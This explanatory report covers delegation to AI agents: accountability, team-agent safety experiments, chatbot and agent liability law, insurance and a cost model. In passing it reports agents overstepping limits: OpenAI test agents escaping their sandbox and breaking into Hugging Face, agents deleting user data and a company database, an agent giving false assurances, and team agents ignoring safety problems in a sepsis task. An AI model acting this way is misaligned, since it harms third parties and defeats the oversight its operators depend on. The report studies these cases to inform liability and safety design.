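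Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the worker remains accountable after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. They chose the three fields for contrast, and the AI had a different role in each, so the study cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. They also interviewed only workers, not the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. Many of the systems supported or made decisions but did not use tools to act, as AI agents do. An AI agent that handles refunds could still put a clerk in the same position as the bankers.

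According to SmarterArticles, a multi-year field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found that companies expected workers to justify decisions made by AI. When workers had no way to keep learning from the people who heard their explanations, having to explain a decision often became pressure to agree with it.

### When several agents share a task

Responsibility can also become unclear because each part of a system does only its own job. SmarterArticles reports that an article in the journal *Digital Society* calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which anyone's moral responsibility shrinks with each further step that agents carry out. Suppose the shop asks a planning agent to reduce packaging costs. The planning agent tells a second agent to find the cheapest boxes, and a third orders them. The boxes are too thin and the kettles arrive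 cracked, although every agent followed its instructions.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misunderstanding can pass through a whole chain of agents if each one accepts any request that does not break an explicit rule. They use the management term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. They recommend building agents that challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it, even when the request appears safe.

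*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle safety when they work in a team. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

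They could not achieve both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the software treats n patients, the average cost is:

(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n dollars

To stay within $1,000, the software can treat at most 14 patients, so it can catch at most half of the sepsis cases. Catching 95% requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. The experiment therefore measured how agents balanced safety against cost.

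The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In a group of 28 sepsis patients, that means 16 or 17 more missed cases. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

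Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, rationalise it or treat it as someone else's job. The researchers then tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the sepsis task |
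|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Did not close the gap |
| Every programmer is told to take responsibility for the whole system's safety | Did not close the gap |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| Agents share a group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
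| One programmer becomes safety lead, with authority to change any file | Effective with three of the five models |
| Safety lead and written specification together | Reliably matched the single agent |

Giving one agent both the responsibility and the authority to fix problems often worked, while making everyone responsible did not. This supports the objection to naming someone who lacks power. But the safety lead was an AI agent that faced no penalty for failing, so the experiment tested clear responsibility and authority, not accountability in Bovens's sense. All the models were Claude models, and the researchers designed the two goals to conflict. The size of the gap also varied between tasks, and Mythos Preview had the largest gap here but the smallest on another task.

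### What a named owner needs

The interviews and the team experiments suggest that naming an owner is fair and useful only if that person can control the agent, knows what it does and has the power to stop it. Naming the clerk who answers the shop's complaints would achieve little if the clerk cannot change the $500 refund limit, see why the agent rejected a claim or suspend the agent without asking a supervisor. The head of customer service may be able to do all three.

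Control means being able to change the agent's permissions and instructions, or to refuse a use it is unsuitable for. An owner who inherits a finished system should have this control before accepting responsibility for it. The head of customer service cannot control how the supplier trained the model, so the shop should also name someone at the supplier who must answer the shop's questions about defects.

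The owner also needs to know what the agent did and on what grounds, and where it is likely to be wrong. Records that link each action to a delegation help with the first. The bankers' experience shows that an owner who deals with customers needs reasons that also make sense to the customer, including what would have changed the decision.

Anyone with the power to stop an agent must be able to do so in time and without an unreasonable burden. If the head of customer service must justify every suspension but never a decision to leave the agent running, the shop discourages the intervention it expects. The shop could instead require a reason for restarting the agent after a serious complaint, but not for pausing it.

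An owner also needs enough time to review the cases that agents refer. Tomašev and colleagues apply the management concept of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to people who oversee agents. If each agent refers 12 cases a day and each case takes five minutes, an owner with six hours a day for reviews can oversee six agents. With 40 agents, the owner would have nine minutes a day for each, enough to review only one or two of its 12 cases.

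## Liability law and insurance for agents' actions

A named owner can explain a mistake and stop the agent, but someone who lost money will usually want compensation too. Whether they get it, and from whom, depends on liability law, which differs between countries and mostly predates AI agents.

Suppose the online shop also prints customers' photographs on mugs and stores the pictures in their accounts. A customer asks the service agent to delete one duplicate. The agent assures her the rest of her pictures are safe, then deletes all 4,000 of them. The shop has no backup, so she pays a specialist $700 to recover the pictures from a broken hard drive at home. The shop bought the agent from a supplier, which had built it on another company's model.

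She could try to recover the $700 in three ways.

| Legal route | Who may have to pay | What the customer must prove | Where the agent makes proof hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and agency | The shop | The shop made her a promise through the agent and broke it | Showing what the agent said, and that it was reasonable to believe it |
| Negligence | The shop, the supplier or the model's developer | The defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless and so caused the loss | Showing which precaution was missing and that someone could have foreseen the deletion |
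| Product liability | The supplier, the model's developer, or the shop if it sells the agent under its own name | The software was defective and the defect caused the damage | Showing a defect in software that usually works |

### Promises made by an agent

In law, an agent is traditionally a person who can make agreements on a principal's behalf. The principal is bound if it gave the agent authority, or if it led others to reasonably believe that it had, which lawyers call apparent authority. AI agents are not legal persons, so these rules apply to them only by analogy, but a company can still make contracts through software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviews what they do.

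The shop may have instructed its agent never to make promises about stored pictures. The customer could not see that instruction, so it would be a weak defence if she reasonably believed the assurance. Her case would be much weaker if she had tricked the agent into promising her free kettles for life. She also needs evidence of the conversation, and the shop's terms may limit what it owes for lost data, as far as consumer law allows.

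The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of their ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

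The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, not in contract, although people often cite the case as showing that a chatbot's promise binds the company. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The airline pointed to a page of its website with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other.

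Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

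The ruling is a limited guide to what courts will do with agents. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so a company that submitted the same terms could do better. Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, whereas the shop's agent deleted something. That difference may help the photograph customer, because if she sues over the deletion itself, she does not have to show that she relied on anything the agent told her.

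### Negligence, and the defence that the AI did it

To win a negligence claim, the customer must identify something the shop should have done differently. She could argue that an agent that removes duplicates does not need permission to empty an account, or that a careful shop would have kept backups. Either failure is easier to prove than a fault inside the model, and the shop was responsible for both the permissions and the backups.

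Her case against the supplier or the model's developer is harder. If she repeats her request, the agent may remove one picture correctly, so she cannot easily reproduce the error. The defendants hold the logs and test results, and each can blame the others. The supplier might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out one version of that argument by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

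The law may change few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using this defence successfully, and cited Air Canada's argument as a failed attempt. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it does not make this easier. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

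Courts will therefore have to separate two similar arguments. The supplier is not allowed to argue that the agent deleted the pictures on its own, but it can argue that it tested the agent on 100,000 requests, saw no such deletion and had no reason to expect one. If the court accepts that and finds no other carelessness, the customer gets nothing from the supplier.

### Software as a product in the EU

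Under product liability, the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The supplier is the agent's manufacturer. The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the shop counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the agent. If more than one of them is liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of those liable.

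The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happened | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent destroys a customer's family photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The shop restores the photographs from a backup at no cost to her | Probably nothing to compensate |
| The agent destroys a wedding photographer's working files | No, because they are used professionally |
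| The agent refuses a valid $60 refund | No, because the customer has lost only money |
| The agent sends her photographs to a stranger | Not by itself, although data protection law may apply |

Moffatt's claim would fail here too, because the only loss was money. So would a claim by PocketOS, the company whose database an agent deleted in April. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and notes that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses the bank's agent causes.

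A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice that the agent can make mistakes would not protect the supplier. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes, which weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

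The directive also helps a customer who lacks evidence. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the supplier does not. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The supplier can rebut each presumption, perhaps by showing that her request was ambiguous.

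The supplier escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for AI models, whose developers often cannot explain particular mistakes. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, so a supplier that missed a discoverable defect because it had not looked would still be liable.

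The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet ruled under them. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the same date as the deadline for each country to pass its own law. Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems from that day (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until national law does, so Austrian customers may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

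### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had no customer or outside deployer, so OpenAI was the only company that could have set their limits or watched them.

Even so, Hugging Face would have no obvious claim under contract law or the new directive. It has no obvious contract claim because the agents made it no promise. The directive protects only individuals, and it exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That exemption probably covers an experimental model in a test. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on negligence or other national laws.

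On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on behalf of the state's people. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

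The state makes two legal claims. To prove unfair competition, it must show that OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, so the case will depend partly on what the company said and whether those statements were likely to deceive people. The state does not have to show that a customer lost money as a result.

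The other claim is public nuisance, which requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. A break-in at one company mainly injures that company, so the state needs to show a wider danger. It points to later incidents involving other organisations, and to OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. That figure is good evidence of a recurring problem, but unless OpenAI knew about some of those incidents before the July attack, the figure doesn't help show that the attack was foreseeable.

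Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If other labs had the same problem, OpenAI could look less unusual, but the danger could also look easier to foresee.

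### Who should pay

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law achieves this. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the model should be held responsible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

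Several proposals in Congress, none of them law, would make developers liable under different conditions. Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

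The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would address the gap the Hugging Face case exposed. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But a rulebook for developers does not necessarily compensate the people their models harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also covers the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. In it, the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among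 the companies that build and supply an AI system.

One way to choose among these companies is to hold liable the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the photograph case, that was probably the shop, which could have kept a backup or withheld the permission to empty accounts. If a model update had made thousands of agents start deleting files, the model's developer would have been better placed to prevent it. If developers were always liable, shops would have less reason to limit what their agents can do, and developers would likewise have less reason to fix their models if shops were always liable.

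Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, draw on medieval English law on animals to address who is accountable for what AI systems do. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
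|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Ordinary dog: a city's chatbot that advises businesses | Fox: a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Dangerous dog: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

The owner of an ordinary dog fixes its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Dangerous dogs also need closer regulation. People mostly tolerated foxes, but the creator of a comparable, freely available AI model could still be liable for sharing it maliciously or with extreme carelessness. Medieval communities tried to eliminate wolves, which were dangerous and beyond anyone's control.

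The comparison shows that a dangerous system can be acceptable if its owner can control it and pay for its mistakes. It is less clear how to classify a system whose owner has lost control of it. Farrar calls the Hugging Face break-in one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an obvious owner, and California knew whom to sue. A company could avoid responsibility if the law treated its loss of control as proof that no one was liable.

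### For and against strict liability

Strict liability means a defendant must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Trahan's draft would apply it to AI developers, and the EU directive imposes something close to it for defective products.

The main advantage of strict liability is that it affects whether a company uses an agent at all, as well as how carefully it does so. Suppose a shop saves $3,000 a year in staff time by letting an agent delete customers' pictures, but the agent wrongly deletes ten customers' picture libraries a year, at a loss of $700 each. A confirmation step costs $2,000 a year and prevents eight of the ten losses, so a court would probably expect the shop to add it. The two remaining losses come to $1,400, which is more than the $1,000 the shop would still save by using the agent.

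| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of the confirmation step | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Compensation for the remaining losses | $0 | −$1,400 |
| Shop's annual gain or loss | +$1,000 | −$400 |

Under negligence, the shop isn't liable because it has taken reasonable care, so it keeps using the agent while two customers a year bear the losses. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those losses, so it goes back to having a clerk delete pictures. That is the better result in this example, because the agent costs more than it saves once everyone's losses are counted. The customer also doesn't have to argue under strict liability about what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months.

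Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile uses of agents. In the same example, if customers valued the faster service at $1,000 a year in total and the shop could not charge for it, the agent would be worth using, but strict liability would lead the shop to drop it. Developers face a larger version of this problem, because they would pay for harm in uses they did not choose and may know nothing about. A small supplier could leave the market after one bad year, however careful it had been. And if customers expect full compensation, they have less reason to keep copies of their pictures, although courts can reduce an award when the victim was also careless.

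The case for strict liability is strongest where the defendant controls the agent, the victim had no dealings with it, and outsiders can hardly judge whether the defendant was careful. All three conditions held in the Hugging Face break-in. In the photograph case, the customer chose the shop and the missing backup is easy to prove, so a negligence rule may work well enough.

### When the defendant cannot pay

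None of these rules helps a victim whose defendant has no money. They also do less to encourage care. Suppose a supplier with $200,000 in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million in losses:

expected harm = 1% × $5,000,000 = $50,000 a year

expected payment = 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 a year

The supplier has no financial reason to spend more than $2,000 a year on preventing an expected harm of $50,000, because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of its debt. A $10,000 safeguard that halved the risk would save it only $1,000 in expected payments.

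Insurance can correct this. An insurer that covered the full $5 million would have to charge at least $50,000 a year, and could charge $25,000 less if the supplier adopted the safeguard. The safeguard would then be worth its $10,000 cost. However, a supplier that stands to lose only $2,000 a year on average would not choose to pay $50,000 for cover. Someone else, such as a legislature or the businesses that buy its agents, has to require the supplier to insure.

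The EU directive also lets the customer claim the full amount from any liable company. If the supplier is insolvent, she can still claim from the model's developer, provided the developer is liable too. If no one can pay, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one not funded by public revenue.

A company's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. General liability policies typically pay for injuries and damage to physical property, so they may not cover lost photographs or wrongly refused refunds. Professional liability policies cover financial losses from careless services, and cyber policies often pay to restore data, but an insurer may dispute whether either covers a mistake by an authorised agent. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general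 liability policies. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised.

Before buying an agent, the shop should therefore ask its insurer in writing about particular events, such as an agent deleting customers' data or promising an unauthorised refund. It should also ask which controls the policy requires, because an insurer may refuse a claim if the shop described limits or backups it did not have.

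Agents are also difficult to insure because many of them run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $1 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the shops use the same model and the losses come from a bad update that affects them all at once, the insurer will still pay an average of $1 million a year, but it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. An insurer can protect itself by capping its total payments for failures of any one model, but the shops would then bear most of the loss in the year they most needed the cover.

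## How constraint, monitoring and accountability work together

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has to estimate how often they will happen, how much each will cost and how much of the money the shop can get back. The shop needs the same estimates before it lets its refund agent pay claims without a clerk. A short formula can combine them. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the three conditions interact.

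### The value of one refund

net value per action = b − m − p·min(L, C)·(1 − d·r)

| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit of letting the agent act | $4 of a clerk's time |
| m | Cost of monitoring | $0.50, or nothing if nobody monitors |
| p | Chance of an error | 2% |
| L | Loss from an error without limits | $5,000 |
| C | Cap on that loss | $100 |
| d | Chance that someone detects the error in time | 0.8 |
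| r | Share of the loss that they can then undo | 0.9 |

min(L, C) is the smaller of L and C. An agent that drops the decimal point from a $50.00 refund could cause a $5,000 loss. Monitoring removes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the expected loss, which leaves 28%.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Net value per refund |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or monitoring | 4 − 2% × 5,000 | −$96.00 |
| Monitoring only | 4 − 0.50 − 2% × 5,000 × 0.28 | −$24.50 |
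| Cap only | 4 − 2% × 100 | +$2.00 |
| Cap and monitoring | 4 − 0.50 − 2% × 100 × 0.28 | +$2.94 |

The cap accounts for most of the reduction in loss here because rare, large errors cause nearly all the loss. But a clerk has to handle every claim above $100, so the shop saves its $4 on fewer refunds. The formula leaves out these lost savings.

### When one condition can replace another

Constraint and monitoring can partly replace each other. The refund agent breaks even at a cap of $200 without monitoring and $625 with it, so a shop that watches more closely can set looser limits. If the cap is below about $35, monitoring costs more than it saves. Reliability can replace both, since an agent that made only one error in 1,250 refunds would break even with no cap and no monitoring.

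If r is zero, monitoring after the event saves nothing, however many errors it detects. A spending cap does not help either if the agent emails a customer's home address to a stranger. The shop has to keep the address from the agent or have someone approve the message before it goes out.

Accountability does not directly change the loss. It changes how much of the loss matters to whoever decides to delegate. If that share is s, the decision looks like this:

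value to the decider = b − m − s·p·min(L, C)·(1 − d·r)

When the shop refunds its own money, s is 1. But suppose it becomes a marketplace and takes refunds from independent sellers' accounts. If the sellers can recover only 2% of wrongly refunded money from the marketplace, s is 0.02. With no cap or monitoring, the marketplace gains an average of 4 − 0.02 × 100 = $2 per refund, so it delegates anyway. The sellers lose an average of $98 per refund, so the total is still −$96.

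The marketplace also has little reason to add a cap. A $100 cap would save the marketplace and sellers $98 per refund together, but only $1.96 of that would go to the marketplace. If the cap cost $3 per refund in extra clerks' time, the marketplace would leave it out.

Accountability cannot replace the other two conditions. If a marketplace had to repay its sellers in full but could neither cap nor monitor the agent, it would lose $96 per refund and go back to using clerks. A constraint imposed by someone else can partly make up for missing accountability. If the sellers' bank rejected automated refunds above $100, the sellers would lose at most $2 per refund on average, even if the marketplace never repaid them. Accountability also depends on monitoring, since attribution requires a record of which agent took the money.

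### What economists already know about delegation

Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, studies what happens when one party acts for another and their interests differ. In the standard case, a principal hires a worker whose effort they cannot see. Bengt Holmström, in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), analysed contracts that tie pay to a result partly determined by luck. He showed that another signal can improve such a contract if it carries information about the worker's effort that the result does not.

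An AI agent isn't paid, so the theory applies more naturally to the companies that supply and use it. The shop cannot see how carefully its supplier tested the agent. Suppose a careful supplier's agent makes errors in 1% of refunds and a careless supplier's agent in 2%. Over 100 refunds, the careful supplier's agent has a 37% chance of making no errors, and the careless supplier's agent has a 13% chance. A run of 100 refunds without errors is therefore weak evidence of care, and the shop would learn more by also asking for the supplier's test records.

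Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works better when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does. It works less well when they cannot pay for the whole loss or can expect to escape a lawsuit. Shavell concludes that using both is often best.

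Both of liability's weaknesses lower s in the formula. The supplier with $200,000 in assets could pay at most 4% of a $5 million loss, so its s is at most 4%. A safety rule can impose the cap C directly, but a regulator that knows little about the shop may set it far too high or too low.

### The explanation, premise by premise

The explanation for why people let agents act in some kinds of work and not in others can now be stated as an argument:

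1. People delegate an action when they expect to gain by it.
2. Agents make errors often enough, and some errors cost enough, that many actions would not be worth delegating without safeguards.
3. Constraint and monitoring reduce the expected loss, and accountability makes the decider count more of it.
4. These conditions are much cheaper to meet for some actions than for others.
5. People therefore delegate more where the conditions are cheap to meet.

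The first premise is a simplification, because a company may also adopt agents to keep up with competitors. The second is true of some current agents and actions, but could become false as agents improve.

The third premise creates a problem for the explanation, because accountability can make the decider less willing to delegate. The marketplace delegated without safeguards because it was not accountable for most of the loss, and it would not have done so if it had been fully accountable.

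Accountability can increase delegation when the people who would bear the losses can influence the decision to delegate. For example, sellers have less reason to forbid automated refunds from their accounts if they know the marketplace will repay them. Accountability should therefore best explain which tasks are delegated where customers, business partners or regulators can refuse to let an agent act. Where they cannot, it is more useful for explaining which delegation is justified than which delegation happens.

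### Capability as a rival explanation

Perhaps people simply delegate the work that agents are good at. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure capability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

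These tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Differences that large could explain much of the pattern of delegation.

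Models do worse on some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent with a long time horizon can still be too unreliable to work without safeguards, because the horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, it would succeed 98% of the time on tasks of about 47 minutes. The refund agent would need to succeed at least 99.92% of the time to work without a cap or monitoring, and the agent with the 27-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of about two minutes or less.

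On the same assumption, if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, an agent's error rate on a short task of fixed length would fall about 25-fold in 17 months. The refund agent, which starts with a 2% error rate, would then no longer need a cap. Greater capability could therefore replace much of today's constraint, at least in fields where the trend holds.

AI may be less capable in real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

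### Easy checking makes agents both better and safer

Capability is hard to separate from the three conditions because tasks that are easy to check are easier both to train AI on and to supervise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. In the formula, easy checking lowers m and raises d, and it also lowers p over time.

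Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Open-ended tasks are also hard to supervise, since a manager may need as much expertise to judge a research paper as to write one.

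Developers' choices may widen the gap. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in the United States. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management work is 88% digital but supplied only 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work is 70% digital but supplied 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to specify and verify.

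Comparing industries therefore cannot easily show whether people delegate coding because agents are good at it or because mistakes are easy to catch. Comparisons within one industry are more informative. British financial firms more often let agents send customers automated messages than initiate payments, although entering a payment takes no more skill than writing a message. The harm an error can do and the difficulty of reversing it explain this well, but capability explains it poorly unless deciding whom to pay is much harder than deciding what to write.

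### Early adoption, benefits and regulation

Programmers build agents and may have adopted them first, which can explain why software has so much agent activity. Early adoption is a weaker explanation of what each company permits agents to do. If it were the whole explanation, other industries should grant similar authority once they have used AI for a while, but the large wholesalers in PYMNTS's survey use AI widely and still limit agents to looking things up. Safety-critical software organisations also restrict agents, although they employ programmers.

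The benefit of delegation also varies. If an agent saved $400 of a programmer's time, it would be worth using without a cap even with the same 2% chance of a $5,000 loss, because the expected gain would be $400 − $100 = $300. A company could therefore delegate a long coding job but not a refund, even if it supervised the coding no better. Wang and colleagues, however, find that developers' benchmarks largely neglect highly paid work such as management, where developers should be concentrating if benefits were decisive. This is only indirect evidence against the benefit explanation, because benchmarks measure what developers work on, not what companies deploy.

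Regulation is a rival explanation when it forbids an agent to act regardless of how well people control it. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice as an example, and they list professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition among the other forces that slow AI's effects. But many rules require limits, records or a responsible person, and these fit the explanation because they make constraint, monitoring and accountability compulsory. Regulation also cannot explain every refusal to let an agent act, since a wholesaler, for example, usually needs no special permission to let software reorder boxes.

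The rival explanations probably each account for part of the pattern. Constraint, monitoring and accountability are most useful for explaining why the same company, using the same model, treats two actions differently.

### The same pattern across the sciences

Scientific research offers another comparison because similar agents work in very different fields. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, places systems on a scale from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI can complete ordinary research without them. At L2, AI does substantial work and people verify it. At L3, AI leads and people no longer check each important step.

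| Field | Place on the scale | What holds autonomy back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | The highest of any field, but not reliably L3 | Choosing important problems and abandoning poor ones |
| Chemistry and materials | Advanced L2 | Physical experiments that other laboratories struggle to reproduce |
| Biology | Middle to advanced L2 | Variable living systems and laboratory procedures |
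| Medicine | Early to middle L2 | Patient safety, regulation, liability and human responsibility |

According to *AutoResearch AI*, the same agent design can reach different levels of autonomy in different fields. The level depends on how easily researchers can manipulate what they study, how quickly and cheaply they get feedback, whether they can observe intermediate steps, whether they can reverse an intervention, and how much accountability a final claim carries. Most of these factors correspond to variables in the formula. Cheap feedback lowers m, observable steps raise d, and reversible interventions raise r.

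Constraints can allow AI agents to act autonomously outside software, for example in chemistry. A robotic laboratory can run experiments in a loop if researchers limit it to a defined set of materials and procedures and its instruments can measure the results. Outside those limits, a robot may follow a procedure correctly and still produce something that another laboratory cannot reproduce.

Medicine provides the strongest evidence that capability alone does not explain the limits on agents. The survey attributes the limit there less to technical execution than to safety, ethics and responsibility. However, the survey's placements are expert judgements based on examples, and fast feedback also helps researchers build better agents. Even in computing, a test can show that a program runs faster, but not whether anyone needed the extra speed.

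### When errors spread

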